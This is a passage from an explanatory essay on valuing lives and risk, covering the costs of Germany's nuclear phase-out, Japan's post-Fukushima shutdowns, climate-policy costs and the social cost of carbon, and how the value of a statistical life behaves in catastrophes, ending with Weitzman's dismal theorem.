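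WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) gives a higher estimate of 24,000 premature deaths from the extra coal, an average of 1,600 a year over the 15 years since 2011. Some of the difference may come from later closures, since Germany shut its last three reactors in 2023. But WePlanet campaigns for nuclear power, and the estimate from hourly plant data is more reliable.

### The accident risk at which the closures break even

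The closures also reduced the risk of accidents, and the €3 billion to €8 billion doesn't include that benefit. To see how large the benefit would have to be, we can treat the 12 gigawatts as ten reactors and again assume that a severe accident would eventually kill 20,000 people. That assumption is pessimistic, since UN bodies have projected 4,000 to 9,000 cancer deaths in the areas of the former Soviet Union worst affected by Chernobyl.

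The world's reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year), with two accidents at the top of the international severity scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one in every 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate, closing ten reactors prevents 20 deaths a year on average:

10 × (1 / 10,000) × 20,000 = 20

Even the lowest estimate of deaths from the fuel that replaced Germany's nuclear power is about ten times the estimated number of deaths the closures avert. At that estimate, the closures cost €1.5 billion a year, not counting the deaths, and cause about 190 more deaths than they avert, so they have no cost per life saved.

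An accident does other damage too, and a fair test has to include it. The 20,000 deaths come to €140 billion at €7 million each. Adding €360 billion for lost land and buildings, cleaning up and disruption brings the cost of an accident to €500 billion. The closures are then worthwhile if the annual chance of an accident at each reactor is higher than this:

break-even probability = annual cost of the closures / (10 × cost of an accident)

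| Cost of a severe accident | Break-even chance per reactor-year if the closures cost €3 billion a year | If they cost €8 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| €100 billion | 1 in 330 | 1 in 125 |
| €500 billion | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 630 |
| €2 trillion | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 2,500 |
| €5 trillion | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 6,300 |

If an accident cost €500 billion, German reactors would have to be between 6 and 16 times as dangerous as the historical average for the closures to be worthwhile. At the historical accident rate, an accident would have to cost between €3 trillion and €8 trillion, which is between most of a year's German GDP and nearly two years of it. Jarvis similarly concludes that policymakers would have to overestimate the risk or cost of an accident significantly to think the closures worthwhile.

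### Dearer electricity and evacuation in Japan

Japan's reactors stopped after the Fukushima accident, and power companies burned fossil fuels instead, which raised electricity prices. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) finds that people used less energy because of the higher prices, and that more of them died in very cold weather as a result. It estimates that these deaths outnumbered those from the accident itself.

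The accident is useful for this kind of study because it raised electricity prices for reasons unrelated to people's health or their demand for electricity. But the government was also urging people to save electricity, so higher prices may not account for the whole fall in consumption. On the other hand, the estimate covers only deaths from higher prices and excludes any deaths from the smoke of the extra fossil fuel.

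The comparison also depends on which deaths are counted as caused by the accident. Radiation has killed few people, if any, but Japanese authorities link more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima prefecture to the evacuation and the hardship that followed. Many of those who died were old or already ill.

Shutting Japan's other reactors could prevent only future accidents. If the shutdown killed more people than Fukushima did, it was justified on deaths alone only if it was expected to prevent more than one accident of that size. Keeping 50 reactors idle for four years avoids 200 reactor-years of operation, which at the historical rate removes a 2 per cent chance of a severe accident. Earthquakes and tsunamis may have made Japanese reactors more dangerous than average, but even at ten times the average risk, the chance would be only 20 per cent.

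A short shutdown to inspect every plant's flood defences is much easier to justify. It causes fewer deaths from cold, and if the inspections lead to repairs, the plants are safer for as long as they run.

The evacuation also traded one risk for another. Philip Thomas, a risk analyst at the University of Bristol, and colleagues assessed it using the J-value, which is the cost of a safety measure divided by the most that people could reasonably be expected to pay for the life expectancy it adds. A J-value above 1 means overspending. They found it hard to justify moving anyone away from Fukushima long term to protect them from radiation. They also concluded that the Soviet authorities relocated five to ten times too many people after Chernobyl.

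That is a judgement about long-term relocation. In the first few days nobody knew how much more radiation the Fukushima plant would release, and leaving may have been sensible then. Many families would also have refused to live on contaminated land, regardless of any calculation of life expectancy. But if Thomas and colleagues are even roughly right, much of the harm from a nuclear accident depends on the response to it. A government that planned a better response would reduce that harm, so its reactors would have to be even more dangerous to justify closing them.

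### Reactors that nobody built after Chernobyl

The largest claim about deaths from lost nuclear power concerns plants that were never built. Makarin and colleagues studied the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant and compared how fast each added reactors before and after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. Growth fell by 0.3 to 0.7 reactors a year in the average country. The fall was larger, at 0.7 to 1.2 a year, in democracies, which had 294 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985.

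The researchers used satellite measurements of haze from 2001 to 2020 to compare the air over the city nearest each nuclear plant before and after the plant opened, allowing for changes in population and night-time lighting. They then applied a standard relationship between air pollution and length of life to the reactors that were not built, and estimated that 318 million life-years had been lost since 1986, including 141 million in the United States and 33 million in the United Kingdom. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* reports this as nearly 400 plants not built and more than 800,000 life-years lost for each one.

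The paper is a preliminary draft and warns readers not to take the 318 million literally. The warning is justified because, at HHS's $611,000 per life-year, a single plant would produce almost $490 billion of health benefits, far more than the cost of even the most wasteful construction project.

The National Research Council's estimate can be used to check the figure of 141 million life-years. If coal plants had replaced every American reactor from 1986 to 2020 and caused 5,000 deaths a year, with ten years of life lost per death, the total would be 1.75 million life-years. The figure of 141 million is about 80 times as large. Coal plants were dirtier in the 1980s than in 2005, and the number of American reactors never built could exceed 104, but neither explains a gap of that size. Part of the problem may be that the haze measurements come largely from new plants outside democracies, which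 built hardly any after 2000, so they may be a poor guide to air in the United States.

The role of Chernobyl is also uncertain. Makarin and colleagues find that growth in the number of operating reactors dropped immediately after the accident. Reactors take years to build, so the immediate drop must have come from delays to unfinished plants or from decisions made before the accident, rather than from companies deciding not to start new projects. American utilities had ordered no new reactors since 1978, largely because costs were rising and demand for electricity had slowed, so some of the slowdown would have happened without Chernobyl.

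Even a smaller number of lost life-years could be far more than the accident took. The slowdown also did harm that doesn't depend on the haze measurements, because countries that stopped building kept their old reactors running. Makarin and colleagues estimate that after Chernobyl the average reactor in a democracy became almost four years older relative to reactors elsewhere. The number of incidents they predicted from reactors' age and design rose by about a quarter of its average. The newest designs are expected to have between 3 and 60 core damage events per 100 million reactor-years, compared with about 1,000 for older ones. Fear of accidents may therefore have left people living near more dangerous reactors.

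We can't infer from any of this what the public would have paid for safety, particularly if the nuclear industry's competitors helped bring about the slowdown. In Britain, mining unions sponsored some Labour MPs. After Chernobyl, those MPs began to give many more anti-nuclear speeches than their colleagues, but they didn't speak more often about health or hospitals. In the United States, members of Congress who received more money from fossil fuel companies became more likely to vote against nuclear power after the accident. Newspapers that had relied more on fossil fuel advertising also printed more anti-nuclear articles.

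These are correlations, and some have explanations other than a wish to protect coal. An MP with ties to mining may have believed that nuclear power was dangerous and had more reason to think about it. But if opposition to nuclear power was partly meant to protect coal, the lost reactors are poor evidence of how much anyone would give up to avoid a meltdown.

### What the comparisons leave out

Two severe accidents are too few to establish a rate, as defenders of the closures can point out. If two have happened in 20,000 reactor-years, the upper end of a standard 95 per cent interval is about seven, or one per 2,800 reactor-years. At that rate, Germany's closures would still fail the test if an accident cost €500 billion. If an accident cost €2 trillion, the closures would pass at a cost of €3 billion a year but not at €8 billion.

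The past may also be a poor guide to the worst case. Much of the radioactive material from Fukushima blew out over the Pacific, and a similar release upwind of a large German city could do far more damage. But Chernobyl's reactor had serious design flaws that German reactors did not share, and Germany has no tsunamis. A figure of €3 trillion is hard to reach without assuming that a major city becomes uninhabitable, which nobody can rule out.

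Counting only deaths leaves out most of what Chernobyl cost. Makarin and colleagues report that the emergency response and decontamination involved more than 500,000 people and cost about $68 billion. In 1991 Belarus spent 22 per cent of its national budget on the consequences. Britain restricted sales from nearly 10,000 farms, some until 2012. The €360 billion in the German example is meant to cover losses like these. It is several times the Chernobyl clean-up bill, but a country as densely populated as Germany could lose more.

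Fear is also a harm. A survey described in Scientific American found that, twenty years after Chernobyl, people in Ukraine who had received an extra radiation dose no larger than a year's natural background were less satisfied with their lives. Distrust may explain why 81 per cent of Germans supported the phase-out in 2015. Deschenes offers another explanation, that people can see the danger of a reactor but can't trace a particular death to a particular coal plant.

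If Germans knew the numbers and still preferred the closures, a government would have some reason to respect that preference, though it would be unusually strong. The median respondent in Subramanian and Cropper's survey would give up only about two lives to save one from a different risk. On the assumptions above, the German closures caused at least ten deaths for each accident death they averted. People may well accept some extra deaths to be free of a danger they dread, but there is little evidence that most would accept that many.

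The most important objection for decisions made now is that closing reactors could encourage a country to build wind and solar farms faster, which would replace some of the lost electricity without the smoke. Deschenes and his co-authors allowed for faster investment in renewables and still found that coal and imports filled most of the gap through 2019. While a country still burns coal, a new wind farm can replace either a coal plant or a reactor, and replacing the coal plant saves more lives.

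That reasoning weakens as coal disappears. Once a grid runs mostly on wind, solar and storage, closing a reactor or not building a new one adds little pollution. If the realistic alternative to a new reactor is a solar farm that opens ten years sooner, a safety rule that makes the reactor too expensive may cause no extra deaths. Dividing the rule's cost by the accident deaths it averts then gives a meaningful price per life saved again.

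## Climate mitigation and what has been given up for it

Burning coal instead of running nuclear reactors kills people through smoke, mostly within a few years and fairly near the plant. It also releases carbon dioxide, which keeps the planet warmer for centuries and will kill people on other continents, many of them not yet born. Under climate policy, people pay now to prevent the deaths from warming and a great deal of damage to crops, buildings and incomes.

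It is easy to misjudge how much countries have paid for climate mitigation, because "the cost of climate policy" can mean the modelled cost of meeting a temperature target, the official value of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, or what countries have actually spent and lost. Only the last can show what trade-offs countries have made, and it is the hardest of the three to find.

### The modelled cost of a target

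The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, published its latest estimates in 2022. Its *Summary for Policymakers* compares GDP in 2050 under various targets with what it would be if the policies in place at the end of 2020 continued.

| Target | GDP loss in 2050 | Loss in annual growth, 2020–2050 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C, with little or no overshoot | 2.6–4.2% | 0.09–0.14 |
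| 1.5°C by 2100, after a high overshoot | 1.6–2.8% | 0.05–0.09 |
| 2°C, with a chance above 67% | 1.3–2.7% | 0.04–0.09 |
| 2°C, with a chance above 50% | 0.8–2.1% | 0.03–0.07 |
| 2.5°C, with a chance above 50% | 0.5–1.2% | 0.02–0.04 |

The estimates come from 311 model runs, and each range covers the middle half of the results for its target. The IPCC notes that other kinds of model show higher costs, lower costs or even gains.

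In all of these runs the world economy at least doubles between 2020 and 2050. If it exactly doubled without new policies, the stricter 2°C target would delay that doubling by 7 to 14 months. The yearly shortfalls over the three decades add up to between 20 and 42 per cent of one year's GDP. By comparison, the United Kingdom lost about 6 per cent of a year's output in the first half of 2020.

The midpoints of the cost ranges in the two rows for 2°C imply that raising the chance of staying below 2°C from about 50 per cent to about 67 per cent costs an extra 0.55 per cent of GDP in 2050, or roughly 0.03 per cent of GDP for each percentage point. The two rows come from different sets of model runs, so the true figure could easily be twice or half as large.

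Nobody has paid these prices. The 2°C runs assume that all countries act together, starting by 2025 at the latest, and they did not.

### The damage that the models leave out

The losses in the table are gross, because nearly all the models behind them compare a world that cuts its emissions with an imaginary one that doesn't, yet suffers no harm from the warming. Riahi, Schaeffer and colleagues warn in *Mitigation pathways compatible with long-term goals*, the IPCC chapter that the summary draws on, that this makes the world without new policies look too rich, especially where it warms most.

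Counting the damage that climate policy prevents can greatly change the policy's estimated cost. As an invented example, suppose a model that leaves out damage from warming puts world GDP in 2050 at $200 trillion without the policy and $196 trillion with it, a loss of 2 per cent. If warming would destroy 3 per cent of output without the policy and 1 per cent with it, GDP is about $194 trillion either way, and the policy has almost no net cost.

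Some climate economists argue that the published losses mislead the public for this reason. The IPCC assigns the costs of cutting emissions and the harm from warming to different working groups, which makes it easy to quote the costs alone. Readers also tend to take "a loss of 2 per cent" to mean they will be poorer than today, when it means they will be slightly less rich than they might have been. The economists also object that many models assume an economy that starts out perfectly efficient. Any limit on emissions must then reduce output, because there is no waste for a policy to remove.

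They are clearly right about the missing damage. Their point about efficiency is weaker because, as they concede, it could make the estimated losses larger or smaller. A model that allowed for waste might show gains from insulating houses, but one that allowed for coal miners who can't find other work might show larger losses. *Economic implications of climate overshoot*, a study for the British government by Dodds, Calzadilla and colleagues (2024), has the same uncertainty. In one of its models, avoiding any overshoot of 1.5°C raised the cost of the energy system up to 2050, but in another it sped up growth because companies invested earlier in using less energy and material.

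### How large the damage might be

Estimates of the damage from warming vary far more than estimates of the cost of mitigation. Dodds and colleagues report that the older models, which add up harm sector by sector, put the effect of 1.5°C to 2°C of warming between a loss of 1 per cent of GDP and a gain of 1 per cent. Newer studies make projections from how economies have responded to past weather. Several find that very high emissions would make GDP in 2100 7 to 23 per cent lower, and one finds 60 per cent.

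Much of that gap depends on whether a hot year lowers output only for that year or also slows later growth, which would make the losses compound. Past weather is uncertain evidence on this question because the world has so far warmed much less than these projections assume for 2100. The projections also tend to leave out rising seas, and researchers disagree about how much people will adapt.

One of the best-known estimates of this kind is no longer usable. *The economic commitment of climate change*, published in Nature in 2024 by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), projected that world income would be 19 per cent lower by about 2050. Nature then published two critiques, one of which traced much of the projected loss by 2100 to faulty data for Uzbekistan. PIK announced the paper's retraction on 3 December 2025 in *Authors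 retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change*, after Nature judged the necessary changes too large for a correction.

The three researchers had posted a revised analysis in August 2025 and planned to submit it for peer review, according to Retraction Watch. PIK (2025) told the site that the main conclusions still agreed with the wider literature, including that the harm outweighs the cost of cutting emissions. That may well be true, but it is a reason to rely on the wider literature rather than the 19 per cent figure. The retraction also affected financial regulators. A network of central banks had only just built the paper's findings into its published scenarios, according to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*.

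Other recent estimates do not depend on that paper:

- Mohaddes and Raissi (2024) find that world GDP per head could be up to 24 per cent lower by 2100 under high emissions.
- BCG's *Why investing in climate action makes good economic sense*, a consultancy's report with the University of Cambridge from March 2025, puts the loss from 3°C of warming, compared with less than 2°C, at 15 to 34 per cent of all output up to 2100.
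- 10 New Insights in Climate Science's *Climate change–related labour productivity and income loss*, a review from 2025, counts only the effect of heat on work. It gives annual losses of 0.1 to 0.8 per cent of GDP under low emissions and 1.4 to 4.5 per cent under high emissions.

BCG calculates that its range is equivalent to losing about half a percentage point of growth a year, roughly 6 to 12 times the IPCC's figure for the cost of holding warming to 2°C. This comparison is somewhat too favourable to climate policy, because BCG's figure covers the period to 2100 and the IPCC's only the period to 2050. The review of heat and work gives more cautious estimates, but even these differ between high and low emissions by about as much as the modelled cost of the 2°C target.

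The IPCC concludes that in most of the studies it assessed, the benefit of holding warming to 2°C exceeds the cost over the century. The exceptions assume low damage or discount the future heavily. If that is right, climate policy differs from a lockdown or a reactor closure because most of what people give up comes back later as higher income, to them or their descendants. Agreeing to such a policy therefore shows some patience, but not necessarily a willingness to be poorer for safety.

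### The social cost of carbon

The second quantity, the social cost of carbon, is the value in today's money of all the future harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. To estimate it, economists run a model of the climate and the economy twice, adding a small amount of carbon dioxide the second time. The difference between the runs is the extra harm in each future year. They put a dollar value on that harm, discount it and divide by the number of tonnes added.

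The discount rate has the largest effect on the result because most of the harm is far in the future. Damage of $100 that occurs 60 years from now is valued at $55 today at a discount rate of 1 per cent, $17 at 3 per cent and less than $2 at 7 per cent. Two analysts can therefore agree about how the climate will change and how warming will affect people, yet differ thirtyfold on the value of avoiding a tonne of emissions. There is a reasonable argument for high rates, since people in 2080 will probably be richer than people today and money invested now would grow, but the people who will inherit the damage have no say in the rate.

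The official US figure has changed mostly with such choices. According to Green Institute's *A Carbon Calculation*, it was about $50 a tonne under President Obama and as little as $1 in President Trump's first term. The first Trump administration left out harm to other countries and added a discount rate of 7 per cent. Scientific American's *Act on Climate Emergency Now to Prevent Millions of Deaths, Study Shows* reported in 2021 that the Biden administration had gone back to about $51 as a stopgap. In 2023 the EPA raised the figure to $190, using a discount rate of 2 per cent. It also gave alternatives of $120 at 2.5 per cent and $340 at 1.5 per cent.

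Academic estimates are higher. EcoWatch reports that a working paper co-written by the economist Adrien Bilal estimated $1,056 a tonne. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that even a small chance of extreme warming could outweigh everything else in the calculation.

The federal government now barely uses these figures. In January 2025 President Trump signed an order that disbanded the group of agencies behind the $51 estimate and withdrew its work. In May the White House told agencies to stop putting a value on greenhouse gas emissions except where the law plainly required it. Agencies now assign no value to a tonne of carbon dioxide in most of their analyses, although the harm it does has not changed since 2024.

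These figures, like the official value of a statistical life, are not prices that anyone paid. The social cost of carbon also includes an assumed value for human lives, so dividing it by the deaths that a tonne of emissions causes would partly recover that assumption.

### What countries have paid

In 2025, about 80 carbon taxes and emissions trading schemes covered about 28 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Under a trading scheme, a government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits within that limit. Permits in the European Union mostly cost between €60 and €85 a tonne that year, Sweden's carbon tax was above $130 a tonne, and permits in China's national scheme, the largest in the world, cost less than $15 a tonne. The United States had no national carbon price.

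Governments raised a little over $100 billion from carbon pricing in 2024, less than 0.1 per cent of world GDP. Averaged over all emissions, that is under $2 a tonne. Riahi and colleagues estimate that meeting the 2°C target requires a carbon price of about $90 a tonne in 2030 and $210 in 2050, in 2015 dollars.

Carbon tax revenue is a misleading measure of sacrifice because most of it only changes hands. Suppose a country taxes 30 million tonnes of annual emissions at $40 a tonne, and firms respond by cutting 5 million tonnes. They make only the cuts that cost less than the tax, so the cuts cost between nothing and $40 a tonne, or about $20 on average. The country therefore uses about $100 million worth of labour and equipment to reduce emissions. The government collects $1 billion in tax on the remaining 25 million tonnes and can return that money by lowering other taxes.

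The real cost in this example is 0.02 per cent of GDP, far too small to detect in national statistics. This helps to explain why economists found no clear fall in GDP or employment in European countries that had introduced carbon taxes since 1990. Emissions fell only modestly, by perhaps 4 to 6 per cent for a tax like the one in the example. The evidence covers only the cheapest few per cent of the cuts, and the last few will be much harder, so it does not show that countries can stop using fossil fuels at no cost.

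Carbon prices also leave out much of climate policy. Governments subsidise wind farms, ban some boilers, set fuel standards for cars and pay to close coal plants, and nobody has reliably added up the total cost. Some of these measures cost much more per tonne than a carbon tax would. But emissions that fall because clean power is cheaper involve no sacrifice, and solar panels, wind turbines and batteries have become so cheap that the IPCC thinks keeping polluting systems may cost more than replacing them in some places.

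Emissions themselves give a better idea of how far governments have gone. These are the projections for 2030 that Riahi and colleagues compare:

| Path | World emissions in 2030, billion tonnes |
|---|---|
| Policies in place at the end of 2020 | 54–61 |
| National pledges made before the Glasgow summit of 2021 | 47–57 |
| Immediate action to limit warming to 2°C | 30–49 |
| Immediate action to limit warming to 1.5°C | 21–36 |

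Using the midpoint of each range, reaching the 2°C path meant cutting emissions by 18 billion tonnes from the level expected under existing policies. The pledges would have cut 5.5 billion, less than a third of that, and existing policies were not enough to meet even the pledges. Countries have since announced further policies and targets, but emissions were still rising in 2024, although the 2°C path required them to be well below their 2019 level by the end of the decade. Countries can also abandon their pledges. In January 2026 the United States left the Paris Agreement, under which countries make them, for the second time.

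Cost alone does not explain the shortfall. The IPCC estimates that measures costing $100 a tonne or less could cut emissions to half their 2019 level or lower by 2030, and that measures costing less than $20 a tonne could provide more than half of that cut. A few of the measures would save money.

### From tonnes to lives

To turn a carbon price into an implied cost per life, we need to know how many deaths each tonne of emissions causes. The most widely cited estimate comes from *The mortality cost of carbon* (Bressler, 2021), which used a systematic review of earlier research to add the effect of temperature on death rates to an established model of the climate and the economy. It estimates that if the world warms by 4.1°C by 2100, every 10,000 tonnes emitted in 2020 will cause 2.26 deaths by the end of the century. At that rate, the lifetime emissions of 3.5 Americans, or of 146 Nigerians,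 cause one death.

implied cost per life = price per tonne / deaths per tonne = $50 / 0.000226 = about $221,000

This is the cost per life saved for the most expensive cuts that a $50 price brings about. If the cuts range evenly from free to $50 a tonne, the average cost per life saved is half as much.

An extra tonne of emissions causes far more deaths in a hotter world, because each further fraction of a degree is deadlier. In Bressler's model, climate change kills about 100,000 people a year while warming stays below 2°C, but more than four million a year at 4°C. On a path to 2.4°C, 10,000 tonnes cause only 1.07 deaths. That path is now the more relevant one, since Riahi and colleagues expect warming of 2.2°C to 3.5°C under the policies in place at the end of 2020.

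| Price per tonne | 4.1°C path, central estimate (2.26 deaths) | 2.4°C path, central estimate (1.07 deaths) | 4.1°C path, high estimate (6.78 deaths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $88,000 | $187,000 | $29,000 |
| $50 | $221,000 | $467,000 | $74,000 |
| $90 | $398,000 | $841,000 | $133,000 |
| $210 | $929,000 | $2.0 million | $310,000 |

(Deaths are per 10,000 tonnes emitted in 2020.)

The table omits Bressler's low estimate because it is negative: 10,000 tonnes of emissions prevent 1.71 deaths, since milder winters save more people than hotter summers kill. Cutting emissions would then save no lives on net, so, as with Germany's reactor closures, there is no cost per life saved to calculate. Few researchers think this likely, but it lies within the range Bressler reports. The Climate Impact Lab used records of 399 million deaths and valued the mortality from a tonne at about $39 under high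 emissions. Adding mortality to Bressler's model raises the social cost of carbon by $221 a tonne, from $37 to $258. This increase is nearly six times the Climate Impact Lab's figure, partly because the two studies value a life differently, so the ratio does not show how much they disagree about the number of deaths.

Bressler's count is also incomplete because it includes only deaths from heat and cold, not those from floods, storms, hunger, disease or war, and it stops in 2100, when yearly deaths are still rising. Both omissions make the estimated cost per life saved too high.

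Policies that cut carbon dioxide also tend to cut smoke. Riahi and colleagues report that the health benefits of cleaner air can be about as large as the entire cost of the policy, and possibly larger. If so, the lives saved from heat cost nothing extra. Cutting smoke is also a good reason to act in itself, because it saves lives within a few years, mostly in the country that pays.

Climate policy can also lead to deaths. Badly designed measures would raise food prices by converting farmland to energy crops and forest, and Riahi and colleagues cite estimates that this could put another 80 to 280 million people at risk of hunger. Unchecked warming could cause between 315,000 and 736,000 extra deaths by 2050 through its effect on food. The two ranges can't be compared directly, because the first counts people at risk of hunger and the second counts deaths. Food aid and farm subsidies could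 prevent the harm from climate policy for less than 0.1 per cent of world GDP, but a government that skipped them could lose many of the lives its policy was meant to save.

### Deaths that are sixty years away

Bressler does not discount deaths, so a death in 2095 counts as much as one in 2025. The timing makes this important. A million tonnes emitted in 2020 cause 226 deaths by 2100 on the hotter path, with only five of them between 2046 and 2050 but 40 between 2096 and 2100. That pattern suggests an average date of about 2080. If we treat all the deaths as happening in that year, a $50 carbon price implies the following:

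| Discount rate | Cost per life saved, in present value |
|---|---|
| 0% | $221,000 |
| 1% | $402,000 |
| 2% | $726,000 |
| 3% | $1.3 million |
| 5% | $4.1 million |
| 7% | $12.8 million |

The policy is a bargain at the top of the table, but its cost is close to the HHS limit of $14.1 million at the bottom, even though the climate, the policy and the number of deaths are the same throughout.

Many people find it offensive to count a future death as a fraction of a present one. A less controversial way to bring the figure down is to let the value of a statistical life rise with incomes. If both grow by 2 per cent a year, a 3 per cent discount rate falls to an effective 1 per cent, which gives about $400,000 per life on the hotter path and about $850,000 on the cooler one. Both figures are below $1 million, the OECD's average value of a statistical life for low- and middle-income countries,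 where warming does most harm.

### Paying for other people's safety

At these prices, the world should be cutting emissions much faster. A country that declines to make cuts at $20 a tonne seems to be refusing to save lives for less than $200,000 each. By the reasoning applied to the EPA's rejected rules, that refusal would put an upper limit on what its people will pay to save a life.

That inference fails because most of the lives saved are in other countries. Suppose a country has 1 per cent of the world's population and would suffer 1 per cent of the deaths. When it pays $50 to avoid a tonne of emissions, it spends $221,000 for each life saved worldwide but $22 million for each of its own citizens saved. A government that cared only about its own people, and valued their lives at the full $14.1 million, would refuse. If a hundred such countries all paid, each would benefit from the others'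 cuts, and would again spend $221,000 for each of its own citizens saved. But each would do better still if the other 99 paid and it did not.

Weak climate policy is poor evidence that people place a low value on safety, because it reflects at least as much the difficulty of getting nearly 200 governments to pay for something they all share.

The European Union has kept charging a high price for carbon emissions while much of the world charges little or nothing. It has about 5.5 per cent of the world's people, so a permit price of $80 a tonne works out at between $6 million and $14 million for each European life saved, depending on the path of warming. The figure is probably higher, since Europe is cooler and richer than most places. The OECD's average for its members is about $7 million to $8.5 million per life. Europeans may be paying partly to protect people elsewhere, to have cleaner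 air and buy less imported gas, or in the hope that other countries will follow. They may also not notice the cost, as with other environmental rules.

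## Whether the price of a life holds when everyone is at risk

Multiplying $14.1 million by the number of deaths in a disaster assumes that a million deaths cost exactly a million times as much as one. But the $14.1 million figure is based on people facing risks of around 1 in 10,000. In a catastrophe, each person may face a far larger risk, and everyone may die together, leaving nobody to carry on.

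### Three years of GDP

In March 2020 the economist Luigi Zingales estimated how much the United States should be willing to pay to stop Covid-19 from overwhelming its hospitals. His ProMarket article, *Captured Western Governments Are Failing the Coronavirus Test*, assumed that 200 million people would be infected, and that 0.9 per cent of them would die with enough intensive care and 4.5 per cent without it, a difference of 7.2 million deaths. Zingales valued each life at roughly $9 million, after cutting an initial figure of $14.5 million by 37 per cent because most of the victims would be old.

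7.2 million deaths × $9 million = about $65 trillion

That was three years of US GDP, and Zingales concluded that the country should be willing to stop production for up to three years. When he assumed a third as many infections and half the death rate in crowded hospitals, he still got $8.2 trillion, or 38 per cent of a year's GDP.

David Henderson, who had taught cost-benefit analysis at the Naval Postgraduate School, objected on Econlib (2020) that a three-year shutdown would kill at least 30 million Americans, because nobody would grow food or run power stations. He admitted he couldn't say exactly where the calculation went wrong. A month later, again on Econlib, he raised his estimate to more than 100 million deaths and concluded that the value of a statistical life works for a few lives but not for a million.

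The starvation is the easier part to answer. As one of Henderson's readers pointed out, $65 trillion is the most that a measure saving 7.2 million lives could be worth, and a shutdown that starves 100 million people would kill far more than that. Those deaths have to be counted against the lives saved, as do deaths from the coal plants that replace reactors. Another reader asked why the country couldn't spread the cost over 20 years. That would be about $3.2 trillion a year, or 15 per cent of GDP, which would be painful but wouldn't stop people from growing food.

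Neither reply justifies the $65 trillion figure. That is about $197,000 for every American, including children, to lower the average person's risk of death by 2.2 percentage points. The median US household owned about $95,000, including its home, and willingness to pay can't exceed what people have.

### How the price falls as the money runs out

Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*, calculated how quickly this limit starts to matter. His example is a person with $60,000 to spend and a 1 per cent risk of dying this year, who values small risk reductions at $10 million per statistical life. As the person's money runs down, that value falls in the same proportion.

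| Reduction in the person's risk | Most the person would pay | Price per statistical life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $992 | $9.9 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $9,210 | $9.2 million |
| 1 in 100 | $48,600 | $4.9 million |

The person in effect buys safety in small steps and has less money at each one. After spending $9,210, the person has about 85 per cent of the $60,000 left, and so would pay roughly 85 per cent as much for the next small step as for the first. If that amount fell at the fastest rate that studies have found as money ran out, the price in the last row would be $3.1 million.

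Even the $48,600 is probably too high. Hammitt thought it implausible because it would leave a household on that income $11,400 a year for everything, when such a household spends about $18,600 on housing and $7,200 on food.

A high risk of death can also raise what people will pay for safety, because those who are likely to die soon have less use for money. Hammitt estimated that someone with an even chance of surviving the year might pay almost twice as much for each small reduction in risk.

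Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020), in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, applied the same idea to a whole country. Their figure of 41 per cent of a year's consumption, to avoid a death rate of 0.81 per cent, would have been 70.5 per cent if every dollar given up had hurt equally. With their preferred assumption about how quickly the pain increases, the correction is simple:

share of a year's consumption worth giving up = x / (1 + x)

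Here x is the uncorrected value of the lives, in years of consumption. For the pandemic, x is 0.705, so the formula gives 0.705 / 1.705, or 41 per cent of one year's consumption. Zingales's $65 trillion was about 4.4 years of US consumption, so the formula gives 82 per cent of one year's consumption, or about $12 trillion. The formula always gives less than one year's consumption because it assumes that people make the whole sacrifice in one year. Spreading the cost over more years would raise the total, as Henderson's reader suggested.

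So Henderson was right that the usual price of a life can fail, but whether it does depends on how much each person's risk changes, not on the number of deaths. When the change is large enough, each person's payment takes a large share of what that person has, and the price falls. A 1 in 100,000 chance of human extinction means 80,000 expected deaths in a world of 8 billion, yet it adds less to an American's risk of death than a year of ordinary road traffic does. At $14.1 million per life, removing it would be worth $141 to each American, too small a sum for limited wealth to lower the price. If the usual price is wrong for extinction at such low probabilities, it must be because everyone dies at once.

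### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009) raised the opposite worry to Henderson's in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. He argued that for some catastrophes, the standard method puts no limit on what a society should pay. He called this result the dismal theorem, and his argument for it has three steps.

Weitzman's argument starts from the assumption that future consumption follows a bell curve, but economists have to estimate the curve's width from a limited number of studies. The true width may be larger than they think. Averaging over all the possible widths gives a curve with a "fat tail", where the probability of a disaster shrinks only slowly as the disaster gets worse. More studies make the tail thinner, but no finite number gets rid of it, because extreme events are too rare to provide much data. Weitzman's guess, which he called unbelievably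 crude, was that doubling greenhouse gases carried a 5 per cent chance of eventually warming the world by more than 10°C and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C.

The second step is strongly diminishing utility, which means that an extra dollar matters much more to someone with little to live on. Economists measure this effect with a number called relative risk aversion, and Weitzman considered 2 a plausible value. At that value, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, and 100 times as much to someone left with a tenth.

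The last step multiplies the two together. These invented figures compare a fat tail with a thin one:

| Consumption left | Value of an extra dollar (today = 1) | Chance, fat tail | Value × chance | Chance, thin tail | Value × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| One hundredth | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 1 million | 0.01 |
| One thousandth | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 1 trillion | 0.000001 |

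An analyst can ignore the worst disasters if the tail is thin, because they are so improbable. With the fat tail, each row adds ten times as much as the one above it, so the total grows without limit. People should then be willing to give up any amount today for one more guaranteed dollar in the future, since they might need it desperately.

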